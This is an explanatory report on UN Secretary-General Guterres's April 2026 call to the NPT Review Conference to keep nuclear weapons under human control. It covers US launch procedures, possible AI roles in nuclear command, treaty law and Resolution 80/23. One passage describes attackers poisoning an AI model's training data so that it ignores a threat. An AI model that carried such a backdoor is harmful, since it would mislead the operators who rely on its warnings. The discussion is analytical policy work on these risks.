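# Guterres's April 2026 call to keep nuclear weapons under human control

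## How nuclear launch decisions are made, and what the NPT and the UN can require

On 27 April 2026, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres asked the members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to ensure that humanity "never cedes control" over the use of nuclear weapons until they are all eliminated. He explained in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties* that artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and other fast-changing technologies compound the nuclear threat. UN News (2026) linked the request to concern about the growing use of AI in military conflicts. He spoke on the opening day of the treaty's Review Conference, which is normally held every five years. The parties use the conference to assess how the treaty is working and try to agree on an outcome document.

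How much the call would change depends on what people and machines already do between the first warning of an attack and a missile launch, and on which international texts can oblige a government to act on it.

### From first warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, inform a decision and carry launch orders. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), assigns NC3 five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting war plans, connecting decision makers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and directing the forces. The American system may have about 250 separate pieces on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's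 *Defense Primer* (2026). Many are now due for replacement, which makes this a natural time to introduce new software. Maintaining and modernising the system will cost an estimated $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear launch procedures than any other nuclear power, so its launch process is the best documented. That process begins years before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it back to written presidential guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners turn the guidance into targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is the "black book", a short menu of strike options that a military aide keeps near the president at all times in a briefcase nicknamed the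 football.

If another state fired ballistic missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations would process the data and pass the result to three command posts: the air-defence command NORAD in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

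Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM now have to judge whether the attack is real. The system compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, because a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The Congressional Research Service calls this "dual phenomenology". But the radars detect a missile later than the satellites do, and could identify an intercontinental missile only roughly ten minutes after its launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a president in a hurry may decide before the radars have provided any data.

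If the teams are confident enough, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would advise if asked. Any of these three might be unreachable, and the president does not have to listen to them.

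The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule that decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president can choose a prepared option from the black book, wait until incoming warheads land, or ask U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) for a new plan. Planners can design a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds.

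A president who decides to launch must prove their identity with a code on a card that officials call the biscuit. The command centre uses the code to confirm that the order comes from the one person entitled to give it, but the code does not arm or unlock anything. The centre then converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

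Launch crews compare the authentication codes in the message with codes from their own safes. On a submarine, four officers reportedly take part in the launch. On land, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews turning their keys is enough to launch them, even if the other three refuse. Crews would also have little basis for refusing, because Knight-Boyle notes that they receive effectively no context about why the order came. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

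### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would take about half that. If the president wants to fire before the attack damages American weapons or the command system, detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch must all happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan put it at six minutes in his memoirs.

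The steps after the decision are quick. Knight-Boyle reports that the Pentagon could send the order within about a minute, and that land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after crews receive it. Submarines need about 15 minutes. So the time pressure falls on the people who assess the sensor data before the decision.

The ten-minute figure applies only to launch on warning, also called launch under attack, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they arrive. A president can also wait, since submarines at sea might well survive a first strike and bombers can take off early. Critics of prompt launch argue that haste could start a nuclear war over a false warning, and that giving up the option would force a president to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that no one would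 be likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Even so, states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and a president who ordered their first use would not be under the time pressure of an incoming missile. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked such a president whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake.

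No comparable public timings exist for most other nuclear powers, though missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would travel a much shorter distance. Governments also define NC3 somewhat differently. In China, Su and colleagues report, the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise use, while an executive council advises. But experts cited by Su and colleagues found that all nuclear-armed states share some features, including high-level deliberation, advance plans, an affirmative decision to use the weapons, and information from both human operators and computers.

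### Where software works now, and where AI could be added

Computers are already used at most stages of the American launch chain. They process the satellite data, combine it with radar tracks, and carry the encrypted order. Launch officers aim the missiles by typing a plan number into a computer. Most of this is conventional automation, some of it decades old, and it leaves people to assess a possible attack and choose the response.

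*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) identifies three main areas where AI could be used. In strategic warning, it could search sensor and intelligence data for signs of an attack. Its uses in targeting could include rapidly revising strike plans. In decision support, it could collect, filter or interpret information, or propose options, for a person who decides. The paper also lists missiles and other delivery systems, along with conventional weapons that could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

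It is hard to establish from outside how much of this has happened. Many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, and General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". AI is attractive because the process allows only ten minutes, and software that recognised an attack sooner would give leaders more time. But it might also report an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one. Because there have been few nuclear crises, developers have little historical data on which to train such a system.

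The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that military AI outside the nuclear forces may also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias a leader towards acting. A related worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

These possibilities complicate the phrase governments most often use, *human in the loop*, which means that a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The American chain would still have a human in the loop if an algorithm assessed the warning, ranked the options and drafted the briefing, as long as the president gave the order. *Human control* is a broader and vaguer term. Its core requirement is that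 people, not machines, decide on nuclear use, but Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define which actions leading to that decision must be left to people.

### The NPT bargain

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon States (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear-weapon States commit under Article VI to pursue disarmament, and all parties may share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use as the treaty's three pillars. None of them covers how a nuclear-weapon State decides to launch. The closest the treaty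 comes is a reference in its preamble to the need to make every effort to avert the danger of nuclear war.

A rule inside the NPT would not bind four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The rule would still cover most of the weapons. SIPRI estimates that the nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, the great majority of them Russian or American. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, and the short timelines matter most for these.

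*NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that a Review Conference lasts four weeks and works by consensus, which in effect gives every party a veto. The rules of procedure allow a vote once all efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never settled an outcome document that way. The institute's table lists five successes in the first ten conferences, counting 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The parties achieved the most in 2000, when they agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and in 2010, when they agreed on a 64-point action plan. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, as did the one that Guterres addressed.

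### What each kind of text can oblige a state to do

A speech by the Secretary-General is not legally binding, so Guterres's call was a request to governments, and only they could act on it. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer, who can bring threats to peace before the Security Council but cannot make laws.

UN General Assembly resolutions, on which every member state has one vote, are recommendations, except for decisions on internal matters such as the budget. Resolution 80/23, of 1 December 2025, is therefore not legally binding, although in it the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over NC3. Such resolutions can contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding, but only with wide support. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to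 infer a ban on their use from a series of Assembly resolutions, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but its five permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon States, and each has a veto.

The outcome document of a Review Conference carries more weight because every party at the conference, including the nuclear-weapon States, has to accept it. Governments do not ratify the document and generally treat its promises as political commitments, though the parties' agreement on what a treaty provision means can guide later interpretation of that provision. The 13 steps of 2000 show how little protection such commitments give. By the next conference, the United States had moved away from its disarmament commitments, and MP-IDSA identifies a loss of credibility as the result. If a conference fails to agree on a document,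 the parties' legal obligations under the treaty remain, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed after the 2026 conference.

Amending the NPT would create a binding rule, but Article VIII makes amendment difficult. A majority of all parties must approve the change, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the proposal circulates. The same states must ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Any one of the five could therefore block it, and the parties have never amended the treaty. States that want a stricter rule can write a separate treaty, as many did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The TPNW has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

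A national pledge is a state's public statement that it keeps humans in control of nuclear use. International law can hold a government to such a statement if it meant to bind itself. In 1974 the International Court of Justice found that France had done so by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. Most pledges on nuclear policy are political, and a later government can drop them. They are also much easier to make than treaties. In the United States, treaties go to the Senate, but non-binding commitments may need no vote there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). According to the same paper, updated in November 2026, it was unclear whether the United States or China had taken any steps in line with their joint 2024 statement on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

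## What Guterres asked for on 27 April 2026

Guterres's call had no legal force, so its effect depended on how governments understood it. He devoted one sentence of a short speech to human control and did not define the term.

### Two requests to the conference

Guterres opened with the decline of nuclear arms control and did not mention AI until well into the speech. He said the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades and some governments were openly considering acquiring nuclear weapons. World military spending had reached $2.7 trillion the previous year, thirteen times what countries spent on development aid. He said the world had forgotten the danger of nuclear weapons, which he called "collective amnesia". He thought the treaty had been eroding for too long because countries had left commitments unfulfilled and trust was declining.

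He then asked the delegates to focus on two points. First, he said countries should keep the promises they had already made under the treaty, without conditions or delays. He wanted them to reinforce the norm against nuclear testing, strengthen the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and agree on measures to prevent nuclear war. Second, he said their discussions should "lay the groundwork for the Treaty to evolve".

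Guterres mentioned human control as part of this request for the treaty to evolve. He first said that AI and quantum computing were adding new dangers to the nuclear threat, and that the treaty was not a relic "frozen in amber". He then said it had to deal with the links between nuclear weapons and new technologies, ensure that, until states eliminate the weapons, humanity "never cedes control over their use", and help more countries benefit from peaceful nuclear science. He did not return to human control, and ended with the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and an appeal for disarmament.

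Guterres put human control under his second request, correctly treating it as something the treaty still lacks. Had he put it under the first, among the measures to prevent nuclear war, he would have suggested that the parties already owed it to one another.

Guterres asked the delegates themselves only to prepare the ground for change through their discussions. He did not propose an amendment or separate protocol, suggest wording for the outcome document, or set a deadline. The conference could reasonably have claimed to have begun what he asked for just by agreeing to study the subject.

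### Reading the control sentence

The subject of the sentence, "It", is the treaty. But a treaty can ensure something only through what its parties do, and Guterres did not say which of them had to act. The closest he came was to say that the treaty "is only as strong as countries' commitment to it". The 186 parties without nuclear weapons have no launch decision to keep in human hands, so in practice the duty would fall on the five nuclear-weapon States. It would not apply to the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

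The verb "cede" is also unclear, and Guterres offered no test for deciding which cases it covers. To cede something is to give it up, usually on purpose. A government would plainly cede control if it built a system that fired missiles by itself whenever sensors reported an attack. The answer is less clear if a leader switched on such a system during a crisis and the missiles launched some hours later, because a person would have made a decision about nuclear use, though not the last one. It is also less clear if officers came to trust a warning algorithm so completely that they stopped checking it, because they would have lost much of their control without anyone choosing to give it up.

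Guterres also did not explain what he meant by "humanity". He probably meant people as opposed to machines. Taken literally, the word would mean humanity as a whole, which does not control nuclear weapons today, since in the United States one person can order their use. But nothing else in the speech suggests that he wanted a collective body to approve a launch. If he meant people as opposed to machines, humanity would still be in control when a president had a few minutes to decide and relied on a computer's assessment of the attack.

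In the official text, Guterres asked for human control over the "use" of nuclear weapons. Lennon's article for the UN's news service, *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*, paraphrased this more broadly, reporting the view that humanity must never cede control "over them", meaning the weapons. That could include control over guarding the weapons, maintaining them or moving them between bases, and a government might want software for any of these jobs without giving it a role in a launch. The official text is the better guide to what Guterres asked for in April, although he had used something close to the broader version in 2023.

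"Use" is broader than the *decision* to use, Guterres's phrase in most of his earlier statements. A president's order satisfies a rule that covers only the decision, but a rule that covers use might also apply to the choice of targets, or to a missile that selects its own route after launch.

It is harder to tell whether the sentence covers decision support, because both sides could quote it in their favour. Software that filters sensor data and ranks options does not use a weapon, and a government that wants it can say that the president remains in control. Someone who thinks control requires an independent grasp of the situation would answer that the software may already have determined the decision by the time the president hears of it.

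Guterres limited the rule to the period before nuclear weapons are eliminated. This made human control a stopgap and avoided suggesting that the weapons would be acceptable as long as people controlled them. But elimination has no date, and the word "never" allows no exceptions before then. The rule as worded would forbid automatic retaliation even to a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike and so had the strongest motive for it.

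The sentence on control does not mention AI, which Guterres named three sentences earlier, alongside quantum computing. News reports brought the two closer together. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted the passage the same day but moved the remark about a relic to a later paragraph, so the AI sentence ran almost straight into the one on control. Linking them is fair, since Guterres had just told the conference that the treaty must deal with new technologies. Even so, the rule he stated applies to any machine, so a launcher that worked by simple switches and seismic sensors would also break it. He did not explain how quantum computing bears on control. The usual worry is that quantum computers could break encryption, which threatens the security of an order more than the human role in giving it.

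### How human control entered his language

Guterres had said nothing about AI or human control at the previous Review Conference, on 1 August 2022. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Tenth Review Conference of the Parties* (2022), he warned that humanity was "one misunderstanding, one miscalculation away from nuclear annihilation", but the dangers he described came from distrust between governments and from crises such as the war in Ukraine. He suggested five areas for action:

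- reaffirming the norm against nuclear use
- working towards elimination
- easing tensions in the Middle East and Asia
- promoting peaceful nuclear technology
- fulfilling the treaty's outstanding commitments and keeping it "fit-for-purpose"

The last of these anticipates his 2026 request that the treaty evolve, though in 2022 he did not connect it with any technology.

Guterres appears to have first raised human control of nuclear weapons in a speech on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons "deeply alarming" and urged states to agree on the general principle that human agency and control are "essential for nuclear weapons ...".

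This is the broad version, which covers the weapons themselves and not only their use. It was also fairly weak compared with his request on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. He called for a legally binding ban on those weapons, with negotiations finished by 2026. He asked only for agreement on a principle for nuclear weapons, and mentioned the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 as a good occasion for decisions on these related issues.

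Two months later, Guterres narrowed the principle to control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he added responsibility for that decision. On 26 September 2023, the International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons, he told the General Assembly that people must at all times be "in control of and responsible for" a decision to use the weapons. Just before this, according to *Secretary-General Urges Nuclear Weapons Consigned to History amid 'Worrisome' Arms Race*, he said governments needed to discuss how nuclear weapons interact with emerging technologies such as AI. In the same speech, he asked the nuclear-weapon States to commit never to use the weapons under any circumstances.

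His June 2024 video message to the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons, was the most explicit of these statements about what might replace human control. In *Warning 'Risk of Nuclear Weapon Being Used Has Reached Heights Not Seen*, Guterres said that "all countries" must accept that decisions on nuclear use are "made by humans, not machines or algorithms". "All countries" includes the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. He also said, as he would again in 2026, that the rule should hold until the weapons are gone. He urged the treaty's parties to start working towards consensus at the 2026 Review Conference, but did not yet suggest that they adopt the rule on human control there.

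Guterres did not yet regularly include the idea in his nuclear speeches. At the disarmament day meeting in September 2024, he mentioned neither AI nor human control. *In High-Level Meeting Marking International Day, Secretary-General Urges Nuclear-Weapon States* quotes him as saying that "until nuclear weapons are eliminated", nuclear-weapon states should commit never to use them.

Guterres returned to the subject of human control twice within three days in September 2025. On the 24th, in another Security Council debate on AI, he made human control over the use of force the first of his four priorities. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) takes its headline from this part of the speech. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that until nuclear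 weapons are eliminated, any decision to use them "must rest with humans, not machines". He again asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, by the following year, but again did not propose one for nuclear command.

On 26 September, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the Plenary Meeting on the International Day* (2025), Guterres asked "States that possess nuclear weapons" to ensure that humans keep "full responsibility and accountability for any decision to use nuclear weapons". He did not use the word "control" here, which could matter because a country can hold a leader accountable for a launch that software set in motion. He also did not name AI. He spoke of new technologies and new domains of conflict, and his examples included hypersonic missiles and deep-sea drones.

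In the April 2026 speech, Guterres called for human control to be secured through the NPT, which he had not done in any of these earlier statements. He did not mention Resolution 80/23 to the conference, although the General Assembly had adopted it nearly five months before. A rule inside the treaty would apply to fewer states than his earlier appeals, which he had addressed to all countries in 2024 and to every state with nuclear weapons in September 2025. It would leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, but it would have the backing of a treaty that the five nuclear-weapon States have already accepted.

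His wording had also changed, from "humans" to "humanity" and from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the use itself. He may have wanted a wider rule, or just a sentence that sounded better in a speech mainly about the survival of humanity. Control was on his mind that year. When he presented his 2026 priorities to the General Assembly in January, UN News reported his remarks on AI under the heading "Keep control of technology".

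### What he said after April

The conference closed in May without an agreed outcome, and Guterres expressed disappointment, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief 'disappointed' after nuclear treaty conference fails to reach agreement*. Over the following months he often repeated that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. He did not apply this to nuclear weapons in his July speeches on AI, and press reports of his later speeches do not mention him repeating his request to the NPT parties.

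On 6 July he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a UN meeting on civilian AI. He said that AI crossed the line between civilian and military uses, and that his main concern on the battlefield was autonomous weapons, which he called "killer robots". He said international law must ban them because some decisions "must remain forever human". He did not mention nuclear weapons. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that he also gave a rule for courts, hospitals and the police: "machines can inform, but humans must decide". The rule bears on the question he had left open in April. In nuclear command, it would permit decision support but leave the launch order to a person. He did not extend it to nuclear command himself, and a court has far more time than a president to check a machine's output.

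Eleven days later, Guterres told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that "Humans must keep control over every life-and-death decision" (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). A nuclear launch is such a decision, but he did not mention it, even though he was speaking in China, one of the five nuclear-weapon States. Most of the speech was about development and access to computing power.

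Guterres used similar language on 22 September in New York, in what *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) describes as his final address to the General Assembly. He said that life-and-death decisions "must never be surrendered to machines", as quoted in *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026). "Surrendered" is close to April's "cedes", but his example was again killer robots. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, saying that Cold War rivals had found ways to reduce misunderstandings and manage escalation, and he wanted governments to treat AI with the same urgency.

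The disarmament day meeting on 29 September was a more natural occasion for Guterres to repeat the call. He had made the point there in 2023 and 2025, and this time he could have told the Assembly what the Review Conference had failed to do about it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026) reports that he said advances in technology were increasing the odds of mistakes and that nuclear weapons "must never decide the fate of humanity". *U.N. warns nuclear danger rising as arms safeguards unravel* (Deeb, 2026) lists more of his requests, including a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policy, and more transparency. Neither report mentions human control, though both are summaries and may have left out a remark about it. In Deeb's account, the warning that AI was adding uncertainty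 to nuclear command and decision-making came from the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman.

On 30 November Guterres sent a video message to the first review conference of the TPNW, which 75 states have joined. He urged the remaining countries to ratify the treaty and said that total elimination was the only guarantee against nuclear use, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of the UN News report. The report contains nothing about AI or human control. This omission is less surprising than the one in September, since the TPNW's members have already renounced nuclear weapons and have no launch decisions to keep in human hands. Guterres again spoke of humanity, this time saying that only humanity could end the danger it had created.

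## The states that want one rule for every nuclear power

States without nuclear weapons had asked for a rule on human control before Guterres took the idea to the Review Conference. On 1 December 2025, 118 governments voted in the General Assembly for Resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. The resolution's demand covers all nine nuclear-armed states, unlike the rule Guterres later asked for.

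### Why states without the weapons ask for a rule

Supporters of a common rule argue that a nuclear launch would harm countries that have no part in the decision. A missile launched by mistake would kill people in the country it hit and, if that country retaliated, in the country that fired it. Fallout would also cross borders, and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and damage harvests on other continents. Governments in Central America or southern Africa have no defence against these effects, so supporters conclude that these governments may at least ask how the decision is made.

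Nuclear reactors offer a partial precedent. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe, governments negotiated conventions on reporting accidents and on reactor safety. The danger gave countries a good reason to ask for rules on their neighbours' reactors, but the conventions bind only the states that joined them.

The nuclear powers accepted in 1978 that every country has a say in preventing nuclear war, when the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament adopted a final document by consensus. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of General Assembly Resolution 80/23, recalls a paragraph of that document under which all states should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, "where possible through international agreement". This supports the right of non-nuclear states to make proposals but does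 not oblige anyone to accept them.

Supporters also complain that nobody can easily verify how far a nuclear-armed state has built AI into its systems, according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. They believe this worsens the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals feel less safe. A government that suspects its rival of automating a nuclear response has a reason to automate its own. A rule that applied to both would weaken that reason, provided each believed the other was following it.

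Several nuclear powers have already pledged to keep people in control, and Resolution 80/23 quotes two of these pledges. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom promise human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The French and British wording is much broader because it also covers the steps that inform a leader's decision.

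Between them, the two pledges cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states. The resolution cites none from Russia, India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

Pledges also depend on which government is in office. Klare reports that the United States voted for an Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, after a change of president. The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to centralised global control over a critical technology. The vote did not withdraw the nuclear pledge made with China, but it is a fair reason to doubt that one administration's statement will guide the next for long.

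The supporters give up nothing by voting for the rule, which weakens their position. None of the 118 has nuclear weapons, so the rule would constrain only governments that did not vote for it. The supporters have a good answer on fairness, because most of them gave up the option of nuclear weapons under the NPT and can reasonably expect something in return. But that does not make the rule effective, because a common rule outlasts a change of government only in the states that have accepted it.

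### The risks named in the preamble

Mexico led the effort. Mexican diplomacy was central to the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and Mexico later helped start the negotiations on the TPNW. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) dates the draft to 16 October 2025. Mexico submitted it with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries then joined as co-sponsors, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and Ireland. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have first-hand experience of the effects of nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union tested them in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them on an island that now belongs to Kiribati.

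The Assembly opens the preamble by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that no one uses them. It recalls the 1978 document, then says that measures to reduce risk are urgent but no substitute for disarmament. The sponsors needed this caveat because many of their supporters worry that rules for handling nuclear weapons safely could make the weapons seem acceptable. The next paragraph covers the growing military use of AI, and the Assembly then turns to what might go wrong.

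It first says that AI could reduce decision-makers' control and oversight, which the Assembly says could lead to "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and "shortened action and response windows". That is, software could give leaders a false picture of events or leave them less time to think. The Assembly considers this most serious at stages such as the decision to launch, and warns of accidental, unintended or unauthorised use.

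The warning that AI will leave leaders less time to decide is uncertain, because earlier detection can also give them more. They would have less time if they or their rivals used the information to act faster, which is plausible in a crisis but not inevitable. The Observer Research Foundation points out that more accurate processing could also reduce false alarms. The Assembly mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, where it could help verify that states are dismantling their weapons, and not for early warning. France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave the missing benefits as their reason for voting no.

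The next paragraph of the preamble lists faults in the technology itself, including malfunction, "exploitation or intrusion", and biases, and says that these could produce hallucinations and other misleading outputs. A hallucination is a false output that a system presents as true. The term mostly describes models that generate text or images. A program that classifies radar signals would more likely raise a false alarm, which falls under the paragraph's broader phrase about flawed or inaccurate outputs.

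Intruders could corrupt a system as well as shut it down. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that an attacker could "poison" a model's training data, for example so that the model ignored a particular threat. The operators might not notice until a crisis. Secrecy makes poisoning harder to guard against, because few outsiders can examine a system that the military keeps isolated. Good results in simulations would not guarantee that a model is reliable, because it may do worse in real operations than in the exercises used to test it.

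The resolution wrongly treats automation bias as something that affects training data and the design of algorithms, rather than a habit of the people who use a system. Mennesson and Harjani rightly attribute the danger to operators under pressure who find a model's recommendation more objective than a colleague's. Engineers might correct skewed data, but a more accurate system could lead its users to check it even less.

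### What the Assembly demands and requests

Under the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, people must maintain control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The Assembly doesn't address this to particular states, so it applies to any state with nuclear weapons, whether or not it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also covers older automation, because of the word "including".

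This rule is wider than the one Guterres proposed five months later, which covered only the use of the weapons. A state could hardly say that its early-warning software fell outside the Assembly's demand. But the Assembly defined neither control nor oversight. Much of the American system already runs on computers that people supervise without approving each step, and it is unclear whether that would meet the demand. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of both words among the questions states still have to answer.

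In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet done so to adopt and publish doctrines on human control. It asks them to affirm the principle and put it into practice. The doctrines should state that NC3 systems that use AI will remain under human control and oversight, and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly also asks these states to report to relevant forums on how they carry this out, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, so a government could publish a general doctrine and keep all the details secret.

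The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" clearly rules out a machine that orders a launch. It might also rule out software that detects an attack and opens the emergency conference at which the president has to decide, since that starts a decision without making it. The sponsors probably meant only the first, but a government could not tell from the text whether its warning system complied.

A larger problem is that the paragraph addresses "nuclear-weapon States", and the Assembly did not say which states it meant. In the NPT, the term covers only the five that the treaty recognises. On that reading, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are subject to the demand for human control but do not have to publish anything about how they meet it. Klare paraphrases the resolution as a call on "nuclear-armed states", which suggests that some readers take the term more broadly.

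The sponsors had reason to keep the NPT's term, because many of the treaty's members avoid any wording that might seem to grant the other four an accepted nuclear status. But sponsors who wanted one rule for every nuclear power would have done better to use Guterres's wording from September 2025, a few weeks before Mexico submitted the draft. He had appealed to "States that possess nuclear weapons", which covers all nine without recognising anyone's right to them.

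In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanging information, that let rivals check their assumptions about each other. The Assembly wants states to develop them in the UN's disarmament bodies, in regional forums and at "meetings of parties to relevant treaties". It does not name the NPT, but the NPT's members were due to meet for the Review Conference less than five months later. Guterres asked them to take up human control, which 118 governments had already said treaty meetings should do.

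The fourth paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

### How states voted

Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, on which every member state sits. The committee approved this one on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the original eight in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

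None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. Six opposed it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, one in the preamble about technical faults and one that put the subject on the 2026 agenda. These votes showed some differences among the nine.

| State | Technical faults | 2026 agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Against | Against | Against |
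| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |

So five of the nine objected even to discussing the subject again a year later. Russia argued that the Assembly should not take it up before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan agreed with the warning about technical faults but thought the resolution covered too few of the risks.

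Alliances best explain how the non-nuclear states voted. None of the 32 members of NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, voted in favour in the committee. The three with their own nuclear weapons voted against, and the other 29 abstained, making up about two-thirds of all abstentions. The only European Union members to vote in favour were Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the four outside NATO. Japan and South Korea, which also depend on American protection, abstained too. The main exception was Australia, which relies on the same protection but voted in favour of both the whole text and the two paragraphs.

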